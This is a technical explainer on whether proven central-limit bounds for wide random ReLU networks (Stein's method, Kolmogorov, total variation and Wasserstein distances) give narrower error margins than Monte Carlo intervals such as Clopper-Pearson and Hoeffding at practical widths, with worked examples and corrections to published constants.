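# Do proven Gaussian approximation bounds for neural networks ever beat Monte Carlo confidence intervals at practical widths?

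## What is estimated and what the two error statements mean

A neural network is a function made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and adds a constant, its bias. A fixed nonlinear function then transforms the result before the next layer uses it. Before training, software sets the weights and biases at random, so the output at any given input is a random number. When the layers are wide, the distribution of that number is close to a Gaussian, or bell curve. Quantitative central limit theorems bound its distance from a Gaussian at a given width.

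A Gaussian approximation theorem lets someone answer questions about random networks without running any. To estimate the probability that the output exceeds a threshold, one computes the Gaussian probability and attaches the theorem's error bound. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, in which one runs many randomly drawn networks, averages the results and attaches a confidence interval. Both methods give a number with a margin of error, and the question is which margin is narrower for the same amount of computing at the widths people use, roughly 100 to 20,000 neurons per layer.

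### The network and its Gaussian limit

*Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (Favaro, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition of a fully connected network. The input x is a list of n₀ numbers. The first layer computes z⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾, where W⁽¹⁾ is a matrix of weights and b⁽¹⁾ a list of biases. Every later layer computes z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾σ(z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) + b⁽ˡ⁾, where σ is the activation function, applied to each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(t, 0). The depth L is the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output, and the width n is the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

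Random initialisation means the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance C_W divided by the size of the previous layer, and the biases are independent Gaussians with variance C_b. Dividing by the layer size stops a sum over n neurons from growing with n. Setting C_W = 2 and C_b = 0 gives He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks.

The Gaussian limit comes from the structure of the last layer. Suppose someone reveals all the weights and biases up to the last hidden layer, but not those of the output. The output is then a sum of independent Gaussians with known coefficients, which is exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance

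C_b + (C_W / n) × (the sum of σ(z_j)² over the n neurons of the last hidden layer).

This variance depends on the earlier weights, so it is also random. Given those weights, the output is Gaussian with mean zero, so its overall distribution is a mixture of zero-mean Gaussians with different variances. The random part of the variance is an average over n neurons, so its fluctuations shrink roughly as 1/√n, and the mixture approaches a single Gaussian as n grows. In a network with no hidden layer, the variance is fixed and the output is exactly Gaussian.

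A recursion gives the variance of the limiting Gaussian at each layer. If the limiting variance at one layer is K, the variance at the next is C_b + C_W E[σ(G)²], where G is Gaussian with mean zero and variance K. For the ReLU, E[σ(G)²] = K/2, so under He initialisation the variance stays the same from layer to layer.

Gaussian weights make this argument convenient, but it doesn't require them. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) proves convergence for any independent, identically distributed weights with enough finite moments, provided the biases are Gaussian. The output is then a sum of many small independent contributions, as in the classical central limit theorem.

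### Random weights or random inputs

"Expected output of a random network" can mean either of two largely unrelated quantities. The random-weight average is taken over random draws of the weights for a fixed input, while the fixed-network average is taken over random inputs for one fixed set of weights.

One example of a random-weight average is the fraction of randomly drawn networks whose output exceeds 2. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, C_W = C_b = 1 and an input of all zeros, each hidden neuron receives only its own bias, a standard Gaussian, and the limiting variance of the output is 1 + ½ = 1.5. Under the Gaussian limit, the fraction is 5.1%. This figure describes the population of networks and need not describe any single network.

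An example of a fixed-network average is the mean output of a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and fixed weights that computes 3·max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0). If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, max(x, 0) averages about 0.399, so the output averages 2 × 0.399, or about 0.80. If the weights of the same architecture are instead redrawn under He initialisation, the average output over the redraws is exactly zero at every input, because each set of output weights is as likely as the same set with its signs flipped. The 0.80 therefore can't be inferred from the random-weight average, even if that average is known exactly. The fixed network's output over random inputs is also far from Gaussian, since it is exactly zero a quarter of the time.

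Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, borrow two terms from statistical physics, calling the average over random weights "annealed" and the average for fixed weights "quenched". (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) They call the distinction critical and observe that the literature on wide random networks deals almost exclusively with fixed inputs and random weights. Their method, cumulant propagation, estimates the fixed-network average. Random weights enter their analysis only when they score the method. They compare each estimate with the truth for that particular network, then average the squared errors over many networks. The averaged error is easy to misread as a result about the random-weight average.

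Which average matters depends on the application. In *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023), Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues consider the average over random weights for a practitioner who is choosing the depth, widths and weight variances before training and wants the initial outputs to fall near the target values. Random networks also serve as priors in Bayesian statistics, where the distribution over weights is the object of interest. Someone who already has a network needs the average over inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, is concerned with the probability that a given AI model produces a catastrophic output on a random input. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) treats that probability as an average over inputs for a particular model, so a theorem about the random-weight average does not determine it, however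 tight the bound.

### Turning a distance into an interval

A quantitative central limit theorem for a neural network bounds the distance between the distribution of the network's output X and that of the Gaussian G that approximates it.

The Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference between P(X ≤ t) and P(G ≤ t) over all thresholds t. If a theorem bounds it by D, then the probability that the output falls below any given threshold differs from the Gaussian probability by at most D. The same bound applies to the probability of exceeding the threshold. The probability of landing between two thresholds is a difference of two such probabilities, so its error can be as large as 2D.

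The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, including scattered sets that no single threshold describes. It is never smaller than the Kolmogorov distance. If D bounds the total variation distance, the interval for any event's probability is its Gaussian probability plus or minus D. Apollonio and colleagues write their results in this form and call this "localization of the output".

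For the example network of width 1,000, the theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance by about 0.024 and the total variation distance by twice that. Exceeding 2 is a threshold event, so the Kolmogorov bound applies. The probability of exceeding 2 is therefore guaranteed to be within about 2.4 percentage points of 5.1%.

The Wasserstein distance bounds errors in averages rather than in probabilities. If each distribution is a pile of sand along a line, it is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. By a classical duality theorem, it also equals the largest difference between the averages of h(X) and h(G) over all functions h whose slope never exceeds 1. If the slope of h never exceeds s, the average of h(X) therefore differs from the average of h(G) by at most s times the Wasserstein distance. In the example, the average of the positive part of the output,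 max(X, 0), is 0.489 under the Gaussian. This function has slope at most 1, and the theorem of Apollonio and colleagues bounds the Wasserstein distance by about 0.023, so the network's average of max(X, 0) is guaranteed to lie within 0.489 ± 0.023.

Two things complicate comparisons between published bounds. As Celli points out, rescaling the output changes the Wasserstein distance by the same factor but leaves the Kolmogorov distance unchanged, so a small Wasserstein bound may only reflect small outputs. A Wasserstein bound also does not convert directly into a margin on a probability, because the function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite slope there. Favaro and colleagues cite the standard workaround, which bounds the Kolmogorov distance by a constant times the square root of the Wasserstein distance. The square root makes a small bound much weaker, turning 0.023 into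 0.15 before the constant is applied.

The comparison requires a theorem that gives a numerical bound. Favaro and colleagues prove that, at a single input, the total variation and Wasserstein distances shrink in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible. They do not give the constant of proportionality. Apollonio and colleagues prove only the slower rate 1/√n, but they give explicit constants, and they note that the faster result cannot be used for localisation because it lacks them. "Proven bound" here means an upper limit whose constants can all be computed, so only the slower result qualifies.

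A bound with explicit constants can still be too large to be useful. Celli's general theorem covers many more weight distributions, but its leading factor is 7·2^(4L+16). With one hidden layer this factor exceeds seven million, and it is multiplied by further large factors. At any practical width the resulting bound on a probability error is above 1, so it is vacuous.

There are three errors to distinguish. The true error is the actual distance, which Favaro and colleagues show to be of order 1/n. The proven error is a computable upper bound on that distance, 0.024 in the example, and may be many times larger than the true error. The measured error comes from simulating networks and comparing the results with the Gaussian. It may be an excellent guide to the true error, but it is not a proven bound, and obtaining it requires the sampling that the Gaussian formula was supposed to replace.

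### Two kinds of guarantee

If the weights follow the stated distribution and the activation function meets the theorem's conditions, a proven bound gives an interval that is certain to contain the true probability. This guarantee applies to the whole population of networks with that weight distribution, evaluated at the given input. It does not extend to a trained network or one initialised differently.

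The bound is also fixed by the width, variances and input, so more computing does not make it smaller. A wider network would have a smaller bound, but its output probability would be a different quantity. Narrowing the interval for the original network would require proving a better theorem.

A Monte Carlo interval puts a margin around the fraction of N independent samples that exceed the threshold. At the 95% level, at most one such interval in twenty misses the true value over repeated sampling. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest ways to get a rigorous interval for a probability, gives a margin of 0.136 from 100 samples and 0.0136 from 10,000. The margin falls as 1/√N, so 100 times as many samples make the interval ten times narrower. Wu and colleagues express the same scaling in terms of mean squared error, which is exactly 1/N for N samples after division by the variance of a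 single run.

Raising the confidence level above 95% widens the sampling margin only slowly. With 10,000 samples, cutting the chance of a miss from one in twenty to one in a million widens the Hoeffding margin from 0.0136 to about 0.027. Sampling can't provide certainty, but few practical decisions would depend on the remaining one-in-a-million chance. Sampling also requires much weaker assumptions about the network. It needs only independent draws and the means to run them, whether the weights are Gaussian, trained or chosen by hand.

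### Controlled and uncontrolled approximations

Physicists describe this kind of contrast with the terms "controlled" and "uncontrolled". In *The Hubbard model*, Qin, Schäfer and colleagues (2021) review numerical methods for a standard model of interacting electrons. They call a method controlled if its answer converges to the exact one as some parameter approaches a limit, and uncontrolled if it leaves residual errors that no such extrapolation removes. A University of Maryland physics course page uses the term more loosely, so that controlling an error means being able to bound how large it might be.

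For random networks, the two usages of "controlled" can give different answers. Monte Carlo sampling is controlled in both senses, apart from the small chance that the interval misses the true value, because increasing N reduces the error and the interval bounds it at every N. The Gaussian approximation of a network of width 1,000 is uncontrolled by the definition of Qin and colleagues, because the question fixes the width and there is no other parameter to increase. It is controlled in the other sense only when an explicit theorem bounds its error.

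An uncontrolled method can still be accurate. Qin and colleagues note that the residual errors of uncontrolled methods may not be large compared with the extrapolation or statistical uncertainties of controlled ones. The Gaussian formula could well be more accurate than a Monte Carlo estimate from ten thousand runs. But a user who needs a guarantee can rely only on a proven error bound.

### What counts as beating sampling

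Apollonio and colleagues present their intervals as a way to estimate output probabilities "without resorting to computationally expensive Monte Carlo methods". Their numerical section tabulates the bounds for a range of widths and variances but doesn't compare them with Monte Carlo intervals, so it doesn't show how much sampling would be needed to match them.

ARC's matching sampling principle is a model for a fairer test. An estimator competes with sampling if it takes no more than about the time of 1/ε² runs of the network and its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² samples. An estimator therefore cannot pass by being fast if it is also inaccurate.

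Comparing guarantees requires a slightly stricter version of ARC's criterion, which concerns squared error and does not require the estimator to report an interval. Both methods must estimate the same quantity, so a theorem's probability over random weights cannot be compared with a sampling estimate of a fixed network's average. They must also have the same computing budget. Finally, both error margins must be rigorous, which means comparing a proven bound with a sampling interval that is valid at the actual number of samples. Using the Gaussian's measured error against a guaranteed sampling interval would favor the Gaussian, while using an only approximately valid error bar for sampling against a proven bound would favor sampling.

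At equal compute, whether the proven bound or the Monte Carlo interval is narrower depends on how much compute is available. For one hidden layer, the bound takes a handful of arithmetic operations, far fewer than a single run of the network, so it is the only option when there is too little compute for even one run. With more compute, the bound stays the same while the Monte Carlo interval shrinks, so the interval eventually becomes narrower unless the bound is exactly zero. The two can therefore be compared by the break-even sample size, the number of samples at which the Monte Carlo interval becomes as narrow as the proven bound. The theorem is hard to replace with sampling if that number is in the billions, but it saves very little if a laptop can run that many samples in a second.

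## Working out a proven Gaussian error for one hidden layer

One hidden layer is the simplest case in which the Gaussian approximation has any error. For ReLU neurons under He initialisation, every quantity in the published bounds has an exact value, and the true error can also be calculated. The goal is to estimate the probability, over random weights, that the output at a fixed nonzero input falls below a given threshold.

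### The random variance of the output

Each hidden neuron receives a Gaussian number z with mean zero and variance s² = 2‖x‖²/n₀, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs and n₀ is their number. The n neurons receive independent draws. Given these draws, the output is Gaussian with variance

A = (2/n) × (the sum of max(z, 0)² over the n neurons).

The ReLU sets half of the draws to zero on average, so max(z, 0)² has mean s²/2 and A has mean s². This is exactly the variance of the limiting Gaussian, so the approximation gets the variance right at every width. The fourth power of a Gaussian averages three times its squared variance, so the average of max(z, 0)⁴ is 3s⁴/2. The variance of max(z, 0)² is therefore 3s⁴/2 − s⁴/4 = 5s⁴/4, and that of A is

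Var(A) = (4/n) × (5s⁴/4) = 5s⁴/n.

Errors in probabilities don't depend on the units of the output, so we can measure the output in multiples of s. The limit is then a standard Gaussian, and A has mean 1 and variance 5/n. At width 1,024, the standard deviation of A is 0.070, so the output's variance given the hidden layer typically differs from its mean by about 7%.

All of the error comes from the variation in A. Favaro and colleagues connect this variation to the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for most distributions with heavier tails. This cumulant equals three times the variance of A, or 15/n in this example.

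### Stein's method, step by step

Apollonio and colleagues bound the error with Stein's method, which Charles Stein introduced in 1972. If G is a standard Gaussian, then E[G f(G)] = E[f′(G)] for every differentiable function f whose slope has a finite average, and no other distribution satisfies this for all such f. For any other random variable, the gap between the two sides measures how far it is from Gaussian.

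To apply this to a threshold t, one looks for a function f that solves Stein's equation,

f′(w) − w f(w) = 1{w ≤ t} − Φ(t).

Here 1{w ≤ t} equals 1 when w is at most t and 0 otherwise, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below t. For each t, the equation has one bounded solution, and by a standard lemma its slope is at most 1 in absolute value.

Now put the network's output F in place of w and average both sides:

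P(F ≤ t) − Φ(t) = E[f′(F) − F f(F)].

The left side is the error of the Gaussian approximation at threshold t. The right side still contains the awkward product F f(F), and conditioning on the hidden layer removes it. Given the hidden layer, F is Gaussian with variance A, and the Gaussian identity for that variance is E[F f(F) | A] = A E[f′(F) | A]. Substituting it gives

P(F ≤ t) − Φ(t) = E[f′(F)(1 − A)].

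This is still an exact equation. The inequality enters only at the next step. Since f′ lies between −1 and 1, the right side is at most the average of |1 − A|, which is in turn at most the standard deviation of A. The same argument works for every t, so

Kolmogorov distance ≤ √Var(A) = √(5/n) ≈ 2.236/√n.

At width 1,024 the bound is 0.070. The Gaussian probability that the output exceeds one standard deviation is 15.9%, so the theorem guarantees that the true probability lies between 8.9% and 22.9%.

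The proofs for the other two distances differ only in the lemma that bounds the slope of f. For total variation, which covers arbitrary events, the slope can reach 2, so the bound doubles to 4.47/√n. For Wasserstein distance, which compares averages of functions with slope at most 1, the slope of f is at most √(2/π), so the bound is 1.78/√n in units of the limiting standard deviation.

In general, with bias variance C_b and weight variance C_W, the theorem states that

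Kolmogorov distance ≤ C_W √Var(σ(z)²) / (C_b + C_W E[σ(z)²]) × 1/√n.

The only condition on the activation function σ is that σ(z)² has a finite, nonzero variance. Apollonio and colleagues assume throughout that C_b is positive, but this proof divides only by the limiting variance, so it also covers He initialisation at any nonzero input.

For the ReLU, the formula simplifies to 2.236ρ/√n, where ρ is the share of the limiting variance that comes from the hidden layer rather than the output bias. The output bias is exactly Gaussian, so the output is closer to Gaussian when the bias contributes more of the variance. He initialisation sets the biases to zero, so ρ is 1 and the bound is at its largest.

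### The published constants

Apollonio and colleagues compare their constants with those in an earlier theorem by Bordino, Favaro and Fortini, which also has rate 1/√n. That theorem requires an activation function with two continuous derivatives, so it excludes the ReLU. The comparison uses the cubic activation σ(x) = x³ with a single input equal to 1 and C_b = C_W = 1. The table lists the numbers that multiply 1/√n:

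| Distance | Bordino, Favaro and Fortini | Apollonio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | 2.52 | 0.84 |
| Total variation | 5.05 | 1.68 |
| Wasserstein | 2.01 | 0.67 |

These printed values do not follow from the formulas at the stated settings. At those settings z has variance 2, so σ(z)² is 8 times the sixth power of a standard Gaussian, with mean 120 and standard deviation about 807. The Kolmogorov constant is therefore 807/121, or about 6.67, rather than 0.84. The earlier theorem's formula gives roughly 95. The newer constants are still better, by a wider margin than in the table, but both the newer and earlier constants are much larger than printed. With a constant of 6.67, the bound is vacuous below a width of about 45.

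A second set of published numbers gives the total variation bound for ReLU networks with four inputs and widths from 1 to 100,000. With C_b = C_W = 1 and an input of zeros, the bound is 0.15 at width 100, 0.05 at width 1,000 and 0.01 at width 10,000. These values agree with the formula. With C_W = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 even at width 1, because about 99.5% of the limiting variance comes from the output bias. The largest weight variance in the table is 1, so it doesn't include He initialisation, for which the bound is 0.45 at width 100 and 0.14 at width 1,000.

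Many of the other entries are too small. The problem is visible from scaling alone, without the formula. When the input is zero, raising C_b from 1 to 10 multiplies every bias by √10. The ReLU preserves that factor, so the output is also multiplied by √10. Rescaling cannot change a total variation distance, so the bound for width 1 should stay at 1.49, but the printed value falls to 0.47.

The printed entries match the formula only where the hidden neurons receive numbers of variance 1. Elsewhere they are off by a factor equal to the standard deviation of those numbers. The discrepancy is largest when all four inputs equal 10 and C_b = C_W = 1, where the formula gives 0.44 at width 100 and 0.14 at width 1,000, but the printed values are 0.04 and 0.01. Apollonio and colleagues conclude from the table that the approximation is "very good for any of the choices" of width, variances and input.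 The corrected bounds don't support that conclusion at width 100, although the approximation may still be good there. The discrepancy doesn't affect the theorem or its proof.

### From 1/√n to 1/n

The proof above loses most of its accuracy when it replaces f′(F)(1 − A) with |1 − A|. The exact error is the average of f′(F)(1 − A), and the factor 1 − A has average zero. If f′(F) were independent of A, the positive and negative parts would cancel completely. The replacement discards this cancellation by treating f′(F) as if it always had the worst possible sign.

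Favaro and colleagues keep the cancellation, which is how they reach the rate 1/n. Their theorem holds at any fixed depth and for nearly all activation functions in use, provided the limiting variance is positive at every layer. Although the theorem itself leaves its constants unspecified, an intermediate result in the proof has explicit ones. For any variable that is Gaussian with random variance A, where A has mean 1, it states that

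total variation distance ≤ 8 Var(A) and Wasserstein distance ≤ 4 Var(A).

With one hidden layer Var(A) has an exact value, so the faster rate also yields a proven bound.

The proof applies Stein's method twice. The first application is the one already described, up to the point where the error is the average of f′(F)(1 − A). Favaro and colleagues then bound this average by considering E[g(F)(1 − A)] for an arbitrary continuous function g with values between −1 and 1. Because 1 − A averages zero, subtracting a constant from g changes nothing, and they subtract the average of g under the Gaussian. The result, g(w) minus its Gaussian average, is the right side of another Stein equation, whose solution h has slope at most 4. Conditioning on A as before gives

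E[g(F)(1 − A)] = E[h′(F)(1 − A)²] ≤ 4 Var(A).

The factor 1 − A now appears squared, so the bound involves the variance of A instead of its standard deviation, which improves the rate from 1/√n to 1/n. The slope of f contributes another factor of 2 to the total variation bound, making the constant 8. For threshold events that slope is at most 1, so the same proof bounds the Kolmogorov distance by 4 Var(A).

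In the ReLU example, these bounds are 40/n in total variation and 20/n in Kolmogorov distance. At width 1,024 the Kolmogorov bound is 0.0195, compared with 0.070 from the slower rate, and the guaranteed range for the probability of exceeding one standard deviation shrinks to between 13.9% and 17.8%. Because of its larger constant, the 20/n bound is the smaller of the two only when n is above 80.

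Celli presents explicit constants as compensation for the slower rate of bounds of order 1/√n. For one hidden layer and a single output, a bound can have both explicit constants and the faster rate.

*Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) also proves the rate 1/n. It bounds the relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of difference from information theory, and converts this into a bound on total variation. One term in the bound is proportional to the gap between the mean of A and the limiting variance, and that gap is zero here. The other is proportional to the fourth root of the average of (A − 1)⁸, and this root is about 16/n in the example at large widths. The result improves on Favaro and colleagues mainly for networks evaluated at several inputs, where Stein's method had given only 1/√n.

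To show that the rate 1/n is optimal, Favaro and colleagues compare the average of cos(F) with its Gaussian value. Given A, the average of cos(F) is e^(−A/2). This is convex in A, so its average over A exceeds its value at A = 1, by approximately e^(−1/2) Var(A)/8. Because the cosine lies between −1 and 1, the two averages differ by at most twice the total variation distance. In the example, the distance is therefore above roughly 0.19/n at large widths. Using cos(2F) instead raises the lower bound to about 0.68/n. These bounds establish the 1/n rate, but the constant remains uncertain because the upper bound of 40/n is almost sixty times the lower bound.

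### The true error

The true error can be calculated directly from the distribution of A. Given A, the probability that the output falls below t is Φ(t/√A), so

P(F ≤ t) − Φ(t) = E[Φ(t/√A)] − Φ(t).

Expand Φ(t/√A) as a Taylor series in A around its mean of 1. The first-order term is proportional to A − 1 and averages zero. The second derivative at A = 1 is t(3 − t²)φ(t)/4, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Multiplying by half the variance of A gives the leading term of the error,

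P(F ≤ t) − Φ(t) ≈ (5/8n) × t(3 − t²)φ(t).

This agrees with a more general expansion that Favaro and colleagues sketch, in which the leading correction to the average of any test function is Var(A)/8 times the Gaussian average of the function's fourth derivative.

The error is largest 0.742 standard deviations from zero, where it is 0.344/n. It falls to zero at √3 (about 1.73) standard deviations and changes sign beyond that, so a network's output is slightly more likely than a Gaussian to lie near zero or far out in the tails. At width 1,024, the largest error is 0.00034, and the true probability of exceeding one standard deviation is 15.84%, compared with 15.87% for a Gaussian.

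The next term in the series adds about 0.33/n² at the worst threshold. That changes the answer by 1.5% at width 64 and by 0.1% at width 1,024, so the leading term is accurate enough for any practical width. But the leading term is not a proven bound by itself, because the calculation so far doesn't limit the size of the omitted terms.

Integrating the same leading term gives the other two distances. The table compares the proven upper bounds with the true values for large n. The Wasserstein distance is in units of the limiting standard deviation.

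| Distance | Apollonio and colleagues | From the proof of Favaro and colleagues | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | 2.24/√n | 20/n | 0.34/n |
| Total variation | 4.47/√n | 40/n | 0.88/n |
| Wasserstein | 1.78/√n | 20/n | 0.94/n |

The Kolmogorov bound of Apollonio and colleagues is about 6.5√n times the true error, where n is the width. As the network widens, the bound shrinks more slowly than the true error, so the ratio between them grows from about 65 at width 100 to over 900 at width 20,000. The 20/n bound is about 58 times the true error at every width.

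### Tighter bounds from the same expansion

Much of this gap arises because Stein's method produces one bound that covers all thresholds and any distribution of A with the given variance. Someone who cares about a particular threshold can turn the Taylor expansion into a guarantee instead.

By Taylor's theorem, the error at t is at most half of Var(A) times the largest value that the second derivative of Φ(t/√a) takes over all positive a. Writing u = t/√a, that derivative is u⁵(3 − u²)φ(u)/(4t⁴). The largest size of u⁵(3 − u²)φ(u) is 6.62, at u ≈ 2.86. The result is a proven bound for a single threshold,

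|P(F ≤ t) − Φ(t)| ≤ 4.14/(n t⁴).

At one standard deviation, this bound is 4.1/n. At width 1,024 it is 0.0040, about five times smaller than the uniform bound of 20/n and seventeen times smaller than 2.236/√n. The probability of exceeding one standard deviation is then guaranteed to lie between 15.5% and 16.3%. At two standard deviations the bound falls to 0.26/n, compared with a true error of 0.07/n. Near the centre, where t⁴ is tiny, the bound is too large to be useful, and below 0.67 standard deviations the uniform bound is smaller.

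Even at one standard deviation, 4.1/n is almost fourteen times the true error of 0.30/n. The bound is this loose because it uses the second derivative's largest size for every value of a, and that maximum occurs at a ≈ 0.12. The conditional variance is that small only when the sum of squared activations over the whole hidden layer is about an eighth of its expected value, which practically never happens in a wide network.

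It is easy to treat such cases separately. Suppose first that A is at least ½. The second derivative of Φ(t/√a) can be written as u(3 − u²)φ(u)/(4a²). The factor u(3 − u²)φ(u) is never larger than 0.551 in size, and 1/a² is at most 4. The contribution to the error is then at most 1.38/n, at every threshold. When A is below ½, the contribution is at most 0.63 times the probability of that event. A Chernoff bound, the standard tool for showing that sums of independent terms rarely stray far from their mean, puts this probability below e^(−0.036n). Altogether,

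Kolmogorov distance ≤ 1.38/n + 0.63 e^(−0.036n).

At width 1,024 the exponential term is below 10⁻¹⁵ and the bound is 0.0013, fifty times smaller than the bound of Apollonio and colleagues. The 0.0013 bound holds for all thresholds at once. It guarantees that the probability of exceeding one standard deviation is between 15.7% and 16.0%.

The next table gives the Kolmogorov bounds and the true error at five widths. The column headed "Taylor bound" is the formula just derived.

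| Width | Apollonio and colleagues, 2.236/√n | From Favaro and colleagues, 20/n | Taylor bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.280 | 0.313 | 0.084 | 0.0054 |
| 256 | 0.140 | 0.078 | 0.0054 | 0.0013 |
| 1,024 | 0.070 | 0.0195 | 0.0013 | 0.00034 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.0049 | 0.00034 | 0.000084 |
| 16,384 | 0.017 | 0.0012 | 0.000084 | 0.000021 |

From width 256 upward, the Taylor bound is about four times the true error, because the cutoff is set at ½ and 1/a² is then at most 4. A wider network allows a higher cutoff. At width 16,384, A falls below 0.9 with probability less than one in a million, and raising the cutoff to 0.9 lowers the bound to 0.000026, within 25% of the true error.

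For this network, the proven error is much larger than the true error because the published theorems are so general, and a calculation tailored to the network removes nearly all of the gap. The calculation works because, for a single ReLU layer under He initialisation, A is an average of independent terms with a known distribution, and its mean equals the limiting variance exactly. The hidden neurons of a second layer are not independent, because they all share the random variance produced by the first.

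## Working out a Monte Carlo interval and its cost

Monte Carlo sampling can estimate the same probability for the same network, which has one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons under He initialisation. If k of N randomly drawn networks give an output above one standard deviation, the estimate is p̂ = k/N. The true probability is 15.84%, so 158 is a typical count from 1,000 samples. The examples below use p̂ = 0.158.

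### Four intervals for a probability

The textbook interval is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N),

where z is 1.96 at the 95% level. The square root estimates how much p̂ varies over repeated sampling, and the multiplier 1.96 would be exactly right if p̂ were Gaussian with that standard deviation. But k has a binomial distribution, so this interval relies on a central limit theorem, much as the Gaussian formula for the network does. It is an uncontrolled approximation in the looser sense: it becomes accurate as N grows, but nothing in the formula limits the error at a given N. In the example the margin is 0.0226.

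Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) measured the error by simulation, with true probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At 100 samples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when k is zero, because the margin is then zero too. The example network has about a 0.14% probability of exceeding three standard deviations, so about a quarter of 1,000-sample runs contain no such output, and the textbook interval then contains only zero.

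Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that is valid at every N:

p̂ ± √(ln(2/α)/(2N)),

where α is the allowed chance of a miss, here 0.05. It requires only independent samples with values between 0 and 1. For any other known range, the margin grows in proportion to the range. Because the margin depends only on N and α, a user can work out the sample size in advance. A margin of 0.01, for example, takes 18,445 samples. The drawback is that the margin doesn't shrink when the samples vary little. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, Hoeffding's interval in effect assumes a variance of ¼, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. In the example the variance is 0.133 and the margin is 0.0429, almost twice the textbook one.

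The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. For each candidate probability, one computes the chance of seeing k or more exceedances and the chance of seeing k or fewer. The interval contains every candidate for which neither chance is below α/2. Its ends are quantiles of the beta distribution:

- lower end: the α/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1)
- upper end: the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k).

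The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability, and it contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α at every N. In the example it runs from 13.6% to 18.2%, with a half-width of 0.0231. When k is zero, it runs from 0 to 0.37% instead of collapsing to a point. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a corrected normal approximation, because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than it needs to be. But the Wilson interval is approximate, so it can't provide the guarantee this comparison needs.

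Empirical Bernstein intervals work for any values between 0 and 1 and take advantage of a low variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a one-sided version. Applying it to each side with half the allowed chance of a miss gives

p̂ ± [√(2V ln(4/α)/N) + 7 ln(4/α)/(3(N − 1))],

where V is the sample variance. The first term adapts to the data, and the second pays for having to estimate the variance. In the example the terms are 0.0342 and 0.0102, so the total is slightly wider than Hoeffding's margin. It becomes the narrower of the two above roughly 1,350 samples.

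| Interval | Valid at every N? | Range from 158 exceedances in 1,000 | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | No | 13.5% to 18.1% | 0.0226 |
| Clopper-Pearson | Yes | 13.6% to 18.2% | 0.0231 |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 11.5% to 20.1% | 0.0429 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Yes | 11.4% to 20.2% | 0.0444 |

For a single threshold, Clopper-Pearson is the right choice. Its coverage is guaranteed, and it needs only about 4% more samples than the textbook interval of the same width. The guarantee holds only if the user chooses both the threshold and N before looking at the samples. Someone who keeps sampling until the interval looks narrow enough loses the stated confidence level. Covering every threshold at once requires a wider band.

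### Why unbounded outputs need an extra assumption

A user might instead want the average of the positive part of the output, max(F, 0), where F is the output in units of its standard deviation. This quantity has no upper limit, so none of the three rigorous intervals applies.

Some extra assumption is unavoidable. Consider a variable that equals a billion one time in a million and zero otherwise. Its mean is 1,000, but 1,000 samples will all be zero 99.9% of the time, just like samples from a variable that is always zero. An interval that reliably covers both possibilities must stretch from 0 to 1,000, and a larger rare value would make it wider. Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling*, trace this impossibility result to Bahadur and Savage in 1956.

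A known limit on the variance rules out such cases. If the standard deviation is at most σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives the margin σ/√(αN). For a random network, the limit follows from theory. Under He initialisation F² averages exactly 1, and F is symmetric about zero, so max(F, 0)² averages exactly ½ and the variance of max(F, 0) is at most ½. With 1,000 samples, the rigorous margin is 0.10. The textbook margin would be smaller, about 0.036, because Chebyshev's inequality is conservative.

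### Making the textbook interval rigorous

A quantitative central limit theorem can also supply the error bound that the textbook interval lacks. The Berry-Esseen theorem bounds the Kolmogorov distance between a standardised sample mean and a Gaussian. In the version that Hickernell and colleagues use, the error in the probability of falling below any point x is at most

(1/√N) × min(0.3328(M + 0.429), 18.1139 M/(1 + |x|³)),

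where M is the average of |Y − μ|³ divided by σ³, for samples Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The first term is the same at every x. The second has a much larger constant but shrinks in the tails.

For the yes-or-no outcomes in the example, M is about 2.0. At 1,000 samples the first term is 0.026. A two-sided interval counts it twice, which exceeds the 5% allowance for misses, so the first term alone can't give a 95% interval of any width. The second term can, but only with a multiplier of about 3.6 instead of 1.96. At 10,000 samples the first term falls to 0.008, and a multiplier of 2.12 is enough. This example is only an illustration, because Clopper-Pearson already gives a rigorous interval for counts. Berry-Esseen bounds are much more useful for unbounded outputs.

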